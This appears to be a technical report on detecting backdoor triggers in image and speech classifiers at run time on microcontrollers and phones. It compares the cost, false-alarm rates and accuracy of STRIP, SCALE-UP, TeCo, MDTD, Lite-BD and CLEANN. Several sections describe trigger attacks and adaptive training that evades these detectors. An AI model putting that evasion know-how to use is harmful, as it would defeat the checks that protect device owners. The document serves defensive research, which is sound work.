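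On this chip, steps other than the forward pass also use significant resources. If the device repeats the whole cycle for each blend, including loading and output, resource use does rise elevenfold. If it keeps the clean pictures in internal memory and repeats only the forward pass, the increase is much smaller. A real implementation would probably fall between these two cases.

| Hardware | No test | N = 10 | N = 100 |
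|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4, 120 MHz, fastest software | 0.17 s, 8.7 mJ | 1.9 s, 95 mJ | 17.5 s, 875 mJ |
| STM32N6, whole cycle repeated | 1.8 ms, 0.28 mJ | 20 ms, 3.0 mJ | 181 ms, 28 mJ |
| STM32N6, only forward pass repeated | 1.8 ms, 0.28 mJ | 4.1 ms, 1.0 mJ | 25 ms, 7.4 mJ |

The choice of chip matters more than the choice of N. Running a hundred blends on the STM32N6 would take about as long as classifying one picture without the test on the Cortex-M4, even if the whole cycle were repeated for each blend. The chip also makes a large difference to energy use. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026), a review of energy measurements, reports 0.41 millijoules per inference on GAP8, a chip with eight cores that share the work of each pass, and 12 to 20 times as much on the Cortex-M4 and Cortex-M7 processors in the same study. Eleven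 passes on GAP8 would use 4.5 millijoules, slightly less than one pass on either Cortex processor.

Ordinary microcontrollers are improving too. STMicroelectronics reports in *Latest MLPerf Tiny benchmark results* (2025) that its STM32U3 recognises keywords 48 times a second, using nearly six times less energy than the older STM32L4 series. By that figure, eleven passes on the newer chip would use about twice the energy of one pass on the older one. This result is for sound, and the saving may differ for images.

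### What this means for batteries and reaction times

Suppose a sensor with the Cortex-M4 classifies one picture a minute and has 10,000 joules available, roughly the energy in an AA battery. If only forward passes used power, the battery would last about 800 days without the test, 73 days with ten blends and 8 days with a hundred. In a real device the camera, the radio and the idle processor also use power, so the test would shorten the battery's life by a smaller factor.

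On an embedded board, this background consumption can exceed the energy the test uses. The same review describes a Raspberry Pi 4B with a Coral accelerator that took about 0.6 milliseconds per inference but used 93.5 joules over a 30-second work cycle. An Arduino Nano took about 1.4 seconds per inference but used 2.45 joules. Ten blends would add 6 milliseconds on the Pi, which already drew about 3 watts on average. On the Arduino, they would stretch one classification to about 15 seconds, half the work cycle, and a hundred blends would not fit into the cycle.

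The owner also has to decide what the device does while the test runs. It can hold back the label until the test finishes, or act on the label at once and raise an alarm later. Neither option suits the traffic-sign model on the Cortex-M4. Its test with ten blends would take about six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 80 metres. An alarm that arrives after the car has passed the stop sign is of little use, and holding back the label also delays the reaction to every clean sign.

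The test can require much more computation in systems that plan their own actions. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in world models, which predict how a situation will change if a machine takes a given action. One of the planners they attacked runs a batch of possible action sequences through the model, keeps the best ones and repeats this several times before each step. A test that repeats the planning for every blend would multiply this work. Riaño and colleagues also point out that a detector can flag the trigger during use but cannot restore correct behaviour in a control loop. The machine still needs a safe action to fall back on.

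### Memory and storage

At one byte per colour value, ten pictures of 32 by 32 pixels take about 30 KB and a hundred take about 300 KB. The four microcontroller boards that Zhang and colleagues tested have 128 to 384 KB of working memory. A hundred blended pictures would not fit on two of the boards, and would leave little or no room for the model on the others.

But the device never needs all the blends at once. It can make one, run the model on it, add the entropy to a running total and then overwrite the blend with the next. This takes 3 KB for the current blend and 3 KB for the original picture, however large N is. The original needs its own copy because TensorFlow Lite Micro, the software that Zhang and colleagues used, reuses memory during a forward pass and may overwrite the model's input. The clean pictures can stay in storage, where the boards have 1 MB each. Processing the blends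 one at a time doesn't slow the test, since the chip couldn't have processed them together.

Some models leave too little memory even for this. A large keyword-spotting model used 254 of the Arduino board's 256 KB. One forward pass took 3.79 seconds, so testing one recording with ten blends would take 42 seconds even if there were enough memory.

Storage becomes a problem with larger pictures. At 160 by 160 pixels, ten clean pictures take 768 KB and a hundred take 7.7 MB, while the typical microcontrollers in the survey by Huckelberry and colleagues have 1 or 2 MB. An owner could store smaller pictures and enlarge them before blending. Enlarging blurs the pictures, which may make them disturb the model's predictions less, so the owner would have to set the threshold using the same enlarged pictures.

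Setting the threshold takes extra time. With 2,000 clean samples, the Cortex-M4 would need nearly an hour at ten blends per sample and almost ten hours at a hundred. The owner has to do this only once for each model and can use a faster machine, provided it runs the same version of the model.

### Doing less work

The simplest way to reduce running time is to use a smaller N, blending each input with fewer others. Ten blends were enough for the traffic-sign model, but that result covers only one model with one trigger. Gao and colleagues measured the miss rates for their other models with N = 100, so the low running time and most of the low miss rates come from different settings. Researchers still often test with a large N. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in spiking neural networks, blends each input with 100 others from a pool of 200. Results with a hundred blends may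 not hold on a device that can run only ten.

A device can also stop early on clean pictures, which can save a lot of computation without changing any verdict. A picture passes if the total entropy of its N blends exceeds N times the threshold. Entropy is never negative, so the total can't fall, and the device can skip the remaining blends once the total exceeds that limit.

For example, the CIFAR-10 model with the small trigger had a threshold of 0.28 and a mean clean entropy of 0.97. With N = 10, STRIP flags a picture only if its total entropy is at most 2.8. If each blend of a clean picture has an entropy of 0.97, the third brings the total to 2.91, and the device can stop after four forward passes instead of eleven. For the traffic-sign model, with a threshold of 0.081 and a mean of 0.53, two blends would be enough. These estimates use thresholds that Gao and colleagues set for N = 100,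 and real pictures vary around the mean, but on most models a typical clean picture should need well under half the blends.

Early stopping reduces the average amount of computation but not the maximum. A triggered picture goes through all N blends, as does a clean one with unusually low entropy, so a device that must always answer within a second still has to allow time for the full test. An attacker could also drain the battery faster by keeping a trigger in view.

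Stopping as soon as two blends receive different labels is a different and riskier test. If a trigger fails on 2% of blends, there is an 18% chance that it fails at least once in ten. A picture where this happens would pass if its other blends got the target label. The entropy rule is less likely to miss such a picture because one uncertain blend may not push the total over the limit.

Another way to save work is to test only the predictions that could do harm. A face-recognition lock needs the test only when it is about to open the door. If 5% of pictures lead to such a prediction, a test with ten blends brings the average to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 forward passes per picture. This shortcut doesn't help an attacker who wants to open the door, because a successful trigger always produces a label that the device tests. But the owner does not know the target class and has to guess which labels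 an attacker would want. With a security camera, the attacker may want the label "nobody there", which is also the most common one, so skipping the test for other labels saves almost no work.

When no label stands out, the device can test a random share p of its inputs. With N blends per test, this takes an average of 1 + pN forward passes per input, so testing one picture in ten with ten blends requires two passes on average. But nine out of ten triggered pictures pass without a test. How much this matters depends on how long the trigger stays in view. If a camera takes 20 pictures of a sticker, the chance that the device tests at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the attacker needs only one picture to open a door, the chance that the device tests it is 10%.

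| Method, with N = 10 on the Cortex-M4 | Average passes | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every picture in full | 11 | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Stop early, three blends on average | 4 | 0.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Test the 5% of predictions that could do harm | 1.5 | 0.26 s | 1.9 s |
| Test a random tenth of pictures | 2 | 0.35 s | 1.9 s |

The owner can combine these methods, for instance by testing only harmful predictions and stopping early on those. Sending the blends to a server would take the work off the device, but it would require a connection and reduce privacy. Faster software helps with any of these methods. On a speech model, Zhang and colleagues cut the time per pass from 488.3 to 46.2 milliseconds with an optimised library, a larger saving than skipping nine out of ten blends.

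### False alarms per day

A device that tests one picture a second tests 86,400 a day. At the 1% false alarm rate that Gao and colleagues recommend, it would raise 864 false alarms a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take a person 2.4 hours. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* sets STRIP's threshold for 15% false alarms, as a generally good trade-off with the detection rate. That rate is reasonable for comparing two detectors in a laboratory, but on this device it would mean 12,960 false alarms a day.

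To get only one false alarm a day, the owner would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%. Under the normal curve that Gao and colleagues use, the threshold would be 4.2 standard deviations below the mean clean entropy. For all five of their main models, this threshold is negative, and since entropy can't be negative, STRIP would never flag anything. Setting the threshold by ranking the entropies of clean pictures instead would take at least 86,400 pictures, a full day of recordings that the owner knows to be free of triggers.

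A few of the models might allow such a low false-alarm rate because their clean and triggered entropies were so far apart, but the experiments were too small to show it. Even if none of 2,000 clean pictures causes a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, or 130 false alarms a day.

Consecutive pictures from a camera also resemble each other, so false alarms will tend to come in runs. One odd but harmless scene could set off the alarm for as long as it stays in view. This limits the benefit of reacting only to two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 1% would produce about nine such pairs a day. But a second picture of the same scene will probably also have low entropy, even with new random blends, because these change only the part of the score that depends on the draw.

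Testing fewer pictures reduces both computation and false alarms. Suppose the face-recognition lock opens 20 times a day and runs the test only then, with ten blends each time. That adds 200 forward passes a day, which take about 35 seconds on the Cortex-M4, and delays each opening by 1.7 seconds. At a 1% false alarm rate, the lock would wrongly refuse someone about once every five days, and could ask them for a PIN instead.

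## Can a run-time test work with labels only or without clean samples?

STRIP needs class probabilities and clean samples, but many apps show only the winning label, and many users have no clean samples. Several later tests need less. They also alter the input and rerun the model, but they record only the label it returns. The tester must still be able to feed altered pictures into the model, which is possible in an app that opens photos from the phone's gallery but difficult in one that accepts only live camera images.

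### Counting labels instead of measuring entropy

The simplest label-only test is STRIP with a vote in place of the entropy. *MDTD* (Rajabi, Niu and colleagues, 2023) used a version of this as a baseline for its own test. This baseline blends each picture with 20 clean ones and flags it if at least 10 blends get the same label, which takes 21 forward passes.

Rajabi and colleagues scored the test with F1, here the harmonic mean of the share of triggered inputs it catches and the share of clean inputs it passes. A test that gets 80% of each right scores 0.8. Over six triggers, the vote scored 0.94 to 0.96 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), 0.81 to 0.84 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 to 0.79 on the GTSRB traffic signs. The CIFAR-100 models classified only about half of the clean pictures correctly, so blending probably changed their answers easily. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB scores are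 well below what Gao and colleagues reported for entropy, but the two studies used different models and triggers, and Rajabi and colleagues fixed the rule at 10 votes instead of fitting it to each model.

### Multiplying the pixel values

SCALE-UP needs neither probabilities nor clean samples. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) noticed that when they multiplied all the pixel values, backdoored models usually kept giving triggered pictures the target label, while the labels of clean pictures soon changed.

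Pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The test multiplies them by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts anything above 1 back to 1, and runs the model on the original and the five altered copies. The consistency score is the share of copies that keep the original's label:

S = (number of copies with the same label as the original) / 5

If S is above a threshold, the test flags the picture. This example uses invented labels for the traffic-sign model.

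| Pixel values multiplied by | Clean stop sign | Stop sign with yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | stop | speed limit |
| 3 | stop | speed limit |
| 5 | warning | speed limit |
| 7 | warning | speed limit |
| 9 | speed limit | warning |
| 11 | warning | speed limit |
| Score (S) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the clean sign passes and the test flags the other sign. This can work because multiplication leaves some colors unchanged. A pure yellow square, for example, has full red, full green and no blue, so it stays the same while the rest of the picture turns white.

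The test takes six forward passes, and the device doesn't have to store any pictures for blending. Guo and colleagues report a slowdown of about 5%, but they ran all the copies as one batch. Running them one at a time on a microcontroller would cause about a sixfold slowdown.

On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of 0.928 over six attacks, compared with 0.758 for STRIP. Most of the difference came from the warping attack WaNet and from ISSBA, whose invisible pattern differs from picture to picture. SCALE-UP scored 0.918 on WaNet and 0.945 on ISSBA, while STRIP did no better than guessing on either. Guo and colleagues also tried a version that uses 100 clean samples per class to correct for classes whose clean pictures tend to keep their labels. It raised the average only to 0.933, so an owner without clean samples loses little.

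Guo and colleagues support the test with a theorem that treats the network as a weighted average of its training labels, with more weight on training pictures that resemble the input. Under this theorem, as the number of triggered training pictures approaches the number of clean ones, the network predicts the target class at every scale. Real attackers usually poison a much smaller share, so the evidence for the test in practice comes from experiments. In one encouraging experiment with 0.4% of the training data poisoned, the trigger worked less than 70% of the time, but the test still had an AUROC above 0.95 on the inputs where the trigger worked.

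SCALE-UP has not scored as well in later testing. Le and colleagues tested it against the same nine attacks as STRIP in their 2025 comparison.

| Attack | SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Trojan | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Blend | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Ada-Patch | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Ada-Blend | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| IAD | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| WaNet | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| TaCT | 0.60 | 0.50 |
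| SSDT | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.60 |

SCALE-UP beat STRIP on CIFAR-10, where STRIP averaged 0.69, but lost to it on GTSRB, where STRIP averaged 0.77. An AUROC of 0.21 means that the test usually rated clean signs as more suspicious than triggered ones. Many traffic-sign photographs are dark, and brightening them can leave the sign readable, so clean signs may keep their labels too often.

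Le and colleagues consider the cap at full brightness a built-in weakness. When pixel values are multiplied by 3, every value above one third becomes 1, which can erase a trigger made of mid-range colours or faint differences. This is consistent with the low scores for Blend, whose trigger is a faint image. The whitened picture also probably no longer looks like any of the source classes that TaCT and SSDT depend on.

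*IBD-PSC* (2024) avoids the cut-off by scaling the model's parameters instead of the pixels. In the comparison by Le and colleagues, it averaged 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on GTSRB, but it too was no better than guessing against TaCT on traffic signs. It also needs access to the weights, so someone who sees only labels can't use it.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can defeat it. Guo and colleagues trained a model to label triggered images correctly when they were brightened, and SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. This training also made the trigger so fragile that a little random noise stopped it from working. An owner could therefore add noise to every input as a second defence, but would have to check how this affects their own model's accuracy.

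### Corrupting the picture in fifteen ways

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, a test that looks for uneven responses to noise, blur, compression and other common image defects. When these defects were added to clean pictures, a backdoored model lost accuracy at a similar rate for most kinds of defect. Results varied more for triggered pictures, where the trigger survived some defects at full strength but failed under slight amounts of others.

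TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption to a picture, each at up to five levels of severity. For each kind, it raises the severity until the label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded levels, and a high score is suspicious. With four kinds instead of 15, a clean picture might give the levels 3, 3, 4 and 3 (standard deviation 0.43), and a triggered one might give 6, 6, 1 and 2 (standard deviation 2.28).

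The number of forward passes depends on the picture. The test needs 16, including one for the original, if every corruption changes the label at the first severity level, and 76 if the label never changes. A clean picture whose label changes at level 3 each time needs 46, which would take about 8 seconds on the Cortex-M4, plus the time to compute the corruptions. Liu and colleagues call this computation the test's main limitation. They found that detection stayed good with fewer severity levels, so a device could use only the first level and need at most 16 passes. Using fewer kinds of corruption worked less well, because the test depends on comparing different kinds.

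TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.943 over seven attacks, five image collections and four types of model. Its weakest result was 0.682, against the plain BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT-xs, a compact model designed for phones. STRIP scored 0.736 in the same setting.

STRIP's scores as a baseline vary as widely here as they did for plain patches. Liu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.28 for STRIP against IAD on CIFAR-10, while Le and colleagues report 0.99 with a similar model. A test's lead of 0.1 over a rival is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

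Other researchers have confirmed part of TeCo's result. *IBD-PSC* reports AUROCs for TeCo between about 0.83 and 0.96, in a comparison where SCALE-UP fell as low as 0.31. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested TeCo with 500 clean and 500 triggered inputs on segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of the whole picture, and found it ineffective. STRIP failed there as well. TeCo relies on a clear point at which a single label changes. Segmentation produces thousands of labels and has no such point, so the researchers had to adapt the test, which may explain some of the failure.

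Liu and colleagues also attacked their own test by training models to respond to corruption the same way with and without the trigger. They conclude that such attacks evade TeCo to some degree but sacrifice performance. This is true for BadNets, where the AUROC fell from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the attack success rate also fell, from 95% to 74% or less. ISSBA lost much less performance. In the mildest version, the AUROC dropped from 0.87 to 0.59, while clean accuracy went from 92.7% to 89.8% and the success rate from 97.2% to 91.7%, losses that few buyers would notice. However, the same attack barely lowered TeCo's AUROC on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, where it stayed at 0.91, so an attacker can't rely on it.

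For speech, Wang and colleagues combine the ideas behind STRIP and TeCo in a label-only test, STEP. It applies two sets of perturbations to a recording: overlaying other sounds, which should change the label of clean speech, and mild distortion, which should not. A recording may contain a trigger if its label stays the same under the first set or changes under the second. The second sign helps detect triggers such as a room's echo, which overlaying other sounds destroys. Across seven attacks, STEP had an average AUROC of 97.92% and an equal error rate of 4.54%. It needs clean recordings to learn how both sets of perturbations affect the labels of ordinary speech.

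### Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

MDTD, the test that Rajabi and colleagues proposed, measures the smallest change to an input that changes its label. This is the input's distance from the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the model labels differently. Because a strong trigger pushes the model firmly towards the target class, triggered inputs should lie farther from the boundary than clean ones.

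The test first estimates this distance for a set of clean samples, 500 in most of the experiments, and calculates the mean and standard deviation. It then estimates the distance for each incoming input and flags the input if its distance is too many standard deviations from the mean.

Someone with access to the weights can use gradients, which point towards the nearest change of label, to estimate the distance to the boundary. With labels only, MDTD uses HopSkipJump, which starts from a picture with a different label and moves it towards the input, keeping it just across the boundary. At each step, it uses the labels of many slightly altered copies to work out which way the boundary runs. HopSkipJump typically needs a thousand or more queries per picture. A thousand queries would take the Cortex-M4 about three minutes, so setting the threshold with 500 clean samples would take a day.

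Where the assumption about distance held, the label-only version worked about as well as the tests above. Its F1 scores on CIFAR-10 were 0.82 to 0.93, against 0.81 to 0.84 for the vote. But with a nearly invisible trigger, it scored only 0.12 on GTSRB and 0.03 on Flower102, a collection of flower photographs, while the vote scored 0.74 and 0.79. A separate measurement by Rajabi and colleagues explains the GTSRB result. They used random noise to estimate the distance and got an average of 0.308 for clean signs and 0.239 for signs with this trigger, so the triggered signs were slightly closer to the boundary. The label-only version also scored only 0.50 on Flower102 when the trigger was a white square, which Rajabi and colleagues suggest blends in with white flowers.

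An attacker can also deliberately move triggered inputs towards the boundary by giving some of them their correct labels during training. When Rajabi and colleagues did this with half of the BadNets training pictures, the F1 score of the gradient version fell from 0.77 to 0.16. They call the attack impractical because its success rate dropped from 97% to 71%, but that is still enough for an attacker who wants to open a door and can try twice. The change in labels had little effect with four of the other five triggers.

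No one seems to have re-tested MDTD recently on newer attacks. The amount of computation the label-only version needs is alone enough to make it unsuitable for any device slower than a phone.

### Setting a threshold without clean samples

A test that computes its score without clean samples still needs a threshold, which the owner then has to guess. Liu and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 1 for TeCo on all their models. Accuracy averaged about 79% on a roughly even mix of clean and triggered inputs, and was much lower on some datasets. An accuracy of 79% could mean that the test flags about 21% of clean inputs and misses about 21% of triggered ones, or that it raises no false alarms but misses about 42% of triggered inputs.

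Another problem with SCALE-UP is that its score can take only six values. If 8% of clean pictures keep their label in all five copies, the owner must either accept a false alarm rate of at least 8% or switch the test off. More multiplication factors would give a finer scale but require more forward passes.

Clean samples let the owner measure the false alarm rate, but a firm guarantee takes a lot of them. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, give a rule for setting the threshold of any test with a continuous score. With n clean samples, it can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most α, with probability 1 − δ, provided that

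α > √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the lowest rate the rule can guarantee is 4.3% with 1,000 clean samples and 13.6% with 100. Guaranteeing 1% takes more than 18,000 samples. The actual rate will often be lower than guaranteed. The rule also assumes that future clean inputs resemble the samples, which may not hold when an outdoor camera's view changes from summer to winter.

Even an ordinary threshold can produce more false alarms on new data than intended. Rajabi and colleagues set MDTD's threshold to give 15% false alarms on 500 clean speech recordings, then measured 20.4% to 22.4% on 500 new ones.

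### Removing the trigger instead of detecting it

Purification needs no threshold because it alters every picture to try to destroy any trigger, then uses the model's answer for the altered picture. In a small preliminary study in *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten ways of altering a picture and reversing the change, such as blurring and then sharpening it. Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again was the most effective against five attacks.

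Lite-BD works in two stages:

1. It shrinks the picture and enlarges it with a super-resolution network, a separate model that fills in plausible detail. This network has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to restore the object and not the trigger. If the label differs from the original's, Lite-BD keeps the new picture and stops.
2. If the label is unchanged, Lite-BD splits the picture into n frequency bands, from broad shading to fine detail, and removes one band at a time. If removing a band changes the label, it keeps that version. If several do, it chooses the one without the highest of those bands, which usually damages the content least. If none does, it treats the picture as clean and returns the original.

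The method uses only labels and needs no clean samples. It takes two forward passes if the first stage changes the label and 2 + n if it doesn't. A clean picture whose label doesn't change therefore takes all 2 + n passes, and on most devices nearly all pictures are clean.

Lite-BD is "lite" compared with purifiers that use diffusion models, which are large image generators. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 0.05 seconds per picture, compared with 1.70 and 6.17 seconds for two of those purifiers. But its super-resolution network has to run for every picture. Miah and Bi used two such networks. The standard version of one, Real-ESRGAN, has about 17 million weights, nearly five times as many as MobileNetV2, and doesn't fit on a typical microcontroller.

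With Real-ESRGAN, Lite-BD cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 7.2%. On GTSRB it cut the average from 87.6% to 20.0%, but the plain BadNets patch still worked 54.4% of the time. The first stage had almost no effect on two attacks that spread a regular or smooth pattern over the whole picture, but the second stage stopped most of the attempts that got through.

Lite-BD also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. It treats any change of label as a sign that it has removed a trigger, so when altering a clean picture makes the model misclassify it, the device reports the wrong label. Average clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, from 93.3% to 82.6% on GTSRB and from 93.7% to 73.4% on Fashion-MNIST. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures at least alerts the owner, who can take another picture, whereas Lite-BD gives no warning.

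Stopping the attack also doesn't guarantee the correct label. On MobileNetV1, a small model for phones, Lite-BD reduced the success rate of SIG, an attack that uses a faint wave pattern, from 99.9% to 0.4%, but the model then labelled only 26.2% of the attacked pictures correctly. That may be good enough for a door lock if the wrong label keeps the door shut, but it helps little if a car still mistakes a stop sign for some other sign.

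### Comparing the tests

The times below count only the benchmark model's forward passes on the Cortex-M4, run one picture at a time at 0.17 seconds each. They exclude the time spent altering the pictures, which is trivial for SCALE-UP and considerable for TeCo. For an owner who sees only labels and has a slow chip, SCALE-UP needs the least computation, but its results on traffic signs make it a poor choice for that task. TeCo's published results are more consistent, but it suits a phone or an accelerator better than an ordinary microcontroller.

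| Method | Access | Clean data | Forward passes per input | Time on the Cortex-M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, N = 10 | Class probabilities | Pictures for blending, clean samples for the threshold | 11 | 1.9 s |
| STRIP with a vote, 20 blends | Labels | Pictures for blending | 21 | 3.6 s |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None, or 100 samples per class | 6 | 1.0 s |
| TeCo | Labels | None with a fixed threshold | 16 to 76 | 2.8 to 13.2 s |
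| MDTD with HopSkipJump | Labels | 500 samples | Typically 1,000 or more | 3 minutes or more |
| MDTD with gradients | Weights | 500 samples | One or more gradient computations | Depends on the software |
| Lite-BD (purification) | Labels | None | 2 or 2 + n, plus the super-resolution network | Network too large |

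## Can a test run within a single pass through the model?

STRIP and the label-only tests run the model again on altered copies of each input. A test can instead use a single forward pass and examine the input, the values inside the model, the probabilities it returns or the power the chip draws. This examination also takes time, sometimes more than the pass itself. Tests that read the values inside the model also need white-box access.

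### Rebuilding a picture from clean parts

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a single-pass test for embedded devices. The test approximates each input using pieces of clean data and treats a large error as a sign of a trigger. The owner needs the model's weights and a small set of clean pictures, which don't have to be labelled. The researchers used 430 pictures for GTSRB traffic signs, 500 for MNIST digits and 2,622 for a face-recognition model.

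CLEANN checks the picture before it enters the model:

1. It cuts the picture into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, or 8 by 8 for larger pictures. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels gives 64 patches.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. This describes a patch as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth shading to fine detail. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels becomes 48 numbers. Most of a natural photograph is smooth shading, while artificial triggers often contain much more fine detail.
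3. It rebuilds the patch from a dictionary of 1,000 clean patches. It picks the entry that best matches the patch, works out what that entry fails to explain, looks for the best match to the remainder, and stops after five entries.
4. It compares the remaining error with the errors that clean patches leave, and marks the patch if its error is unusual.
5. It deletes small isolated marks, which are often false alarms, and blanks out the areas still marked.

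A plain sticker may contain little fine detail and pass this check. CLEANN therefore also checks the features just before the model's final layer, where the sticker's effect should be visible. For traffic signs, it compresses the features to 85 numbers, rebuilds them from 50 entries in a dictionary of 420, and looks for unusual errors as before. It then sends the rebuilt features to the final layer. Because the dictionary contains only clean features, rebuilding tends to remove the trigger's influence, and the model may still give the correct label. CLEANN flags the input if either check raises an alarm.

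### Deriving the false-alarm bound

CLEANN comes with a mathematical limit on its false alarm rate. Let e be the error for one patch, a list of d numbers, with d = 48 for a small colour patch. From clean patches, the owner calculates the mean error μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new error from the clean ones is

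D = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

CLEANN marks the patch if D reaches a threshold, ε². Over all clean patches, the average of D is d, whatever the shape of the distribution. Since D is never negative, at most a fraction d/ε² of clean patches can reach the threshold. If more did, they alone would push the average above d. This is a multidimensional version of Chebyshev's inequality.

A picture counts as triggered if CLEANN marks at least one of its patches. With K² patches that behave independently, the false alarm rate for clean pictures is therefore at most

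1 − (1 − d/ε²)^(K²)

For 64 patches and an overall target of 1%, each patch may have a false alarm rate of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/64) = 0.000157, or about 0.016%. This formula assumes that patches are independent, which neighbouring patches are not, but dividing 1% by 64 gives almost the same limit without that assumption.

With d = 48, the threshold ε² would have to be about 306,000. If the errors were normally distributed, a threshold of about 92 would achieve the same rate. The first threshold is so much higher because the bound holds for any distribution, including extremely unusual ones. A threshold of 306,000 could let most triggered patches through.

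All the thresholds that Javaheripi and colleagues list for their experiments are 0.01 or lower. At those values, d/ε² is far greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The researchers presumably measured D on a different scale.

The owner also has to estimate μ and Σ from a limited number of clean patches, N. The limit for one patch then becomes

d × (N² − 1 + Nε²) / (N²ε²)

This bound never falls below d/N, however high the threshold. The 430 clean traffic signs contain 27,520 patches, so d/N is 0.17%, and the lowest rate the bound can guarantee for a whole picture is about 11%. Guaranteeing 1% would take at least 4,800 clean pictures. An owner with fewer can set the threshold by ranking the test's scores on clean pictures, as in STRIP-ViTA, but without a guarantee.

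### What CLEANN caught

Javaheripi and colleagues tested CLEANN on five combinations of pictures and triggers. The last column shows how often the model correctly labeled triggered pictures after CLEANN cleaned them.

| Pictures | Trigger | Attack success without CLEANN | Attack success with CLEANN | Loss of clean accuracy | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White square | 100% | 0% | 0.1 points | 98.7% |
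| GTSRB | White square | 99.4% | 0% | 0 points | 94.7% |
| GTSRB | Firefox logo | 99.8% | 1.7% | 0.4 points | 83.5% |
| Faces | Square tuned to the model | 93.5% | 0% | 0.8 points | 70.1% |
| Faces | Watermark over much of the picture | 58.6% | 0% | 2.0 points | 41.4% |

The loss of clean accuracy also roughly indicates the false alarm rate, because Javaheripi and colleagues count a falsely flagged picture as an error. The face model with the watermark started at 74.9% accuracy, so if its 2-point loss came entirely from false alarms, CLEANN flagged about 2.7% of clean faces. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for the Firefox logo.

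Recovering the correct label works less well when the trigger covers the object. In another experiment on traffic signs, Javaheripi and colleagues varied the size of the square trigger from about 0.4% to 14% of the picture. CLEANN greatly reduced the attack success rate at every size, but recovered fewer correct labels for the largest squares.

All these triggers look the same in every picture and work on every class. The evaluation did not include the warping and source-class attacks that defeat STRIP. A warped picture contains no added patch, so CLEANN's picture check would probably find little to mark, and detection would depend on the features alone.

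### Why one pass can still be slow

Javaheripi and colleagues timed CLEANN on the traffic-sign model, one picture at a time. It took 91 milliseconds per picture (11 pictures a second) on the processor of a Jetson TX2 board and 36 milliseconds (28 a second) on a TITAN Xp, a powerful GPU. STRIP with ten blends took 6 milliseconds on an older GPU, also on traffic signs but with a different model. So on a GPU, CLEANN may well be slower than STRIP, even though it avoids repeated passes.

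Rebuilding patches and features from the dictionaries takes most of the time. The steps have to run one after another, because the device chooses each new entry to fit what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. This leaves most of a GPU idle.

A microcontroller does its calculations mostly one after another, so CLEANN may compare better with STRIP there. Finding five entries among 1,000, with 48 numbers each, takes 240,000 multiplications per patch, or about 15 million for a traffic sign. The feature check adds about 2 million. One pass of the small benchmark classifier takes 12.5 million, so CLEANN would add about as much computation as one and a half passes, while STRIP with ten blends adds ten passes. On the Cortex-M4, classifying and checking a picture would take around 0.4 seconds with CLEANN, compared with 1.9 with STRIP. The estimate for CLEANN is optimistic because it leaves out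 some smaller steps and assumes that the search can use the same fast 8-bit arithmetic as the classifier. The two dictionaries contain about 84,000 numbers, which would fit in the storage of a typical microcontroller. There seems to be no published version of CLEANN for such a chip.

Setting up the test on the TITAN Xp GPU took about 11 seconds for traffic signs and 51 seconds for faces. Nearly all of that time went into compressing the features and building their dictionary. Setup would take longer without a GPU.

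Javaheripi and colleagues also built circuits for CLEANN on an FPGA, a chip whose wiring engineers can configure after manufacture, to speed up the search. The circuits ran the search up to 10 times faster than the ordinary processors and up to 18 times faster than the GPUs. They also did more work per watt, though the power figure is an estimate from the design software.

The FPGA was on a Xilinx VCU108, a development board that costs several thousand dollars. Javaheripi and colleagues made the circuits as parallel as the board's resources allowed and kept all data in the chip's own memory. A cheaper FPGA has fewer arithmetic units and less memory, so the speed-up would be smaller. Most low-cost devices contain no FPGA, and their owners cannot add circuits to a finished microcontroller. The result is mainly useful to manufacturers, who could build a similar search circuit into a future chip.

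Simpler ways of examining a model's features can also take longer than the forward pass. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts tests designed for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model without a backdoor. One of these tests measures how close an input's features in the last hidden layer are to those of clean inputs with the same predicted label. A stop sign with a yellow square gets the label "speed limit", but its features may differ from those of real speed-limit signs. The table shows results for this test on a server with GPUs.

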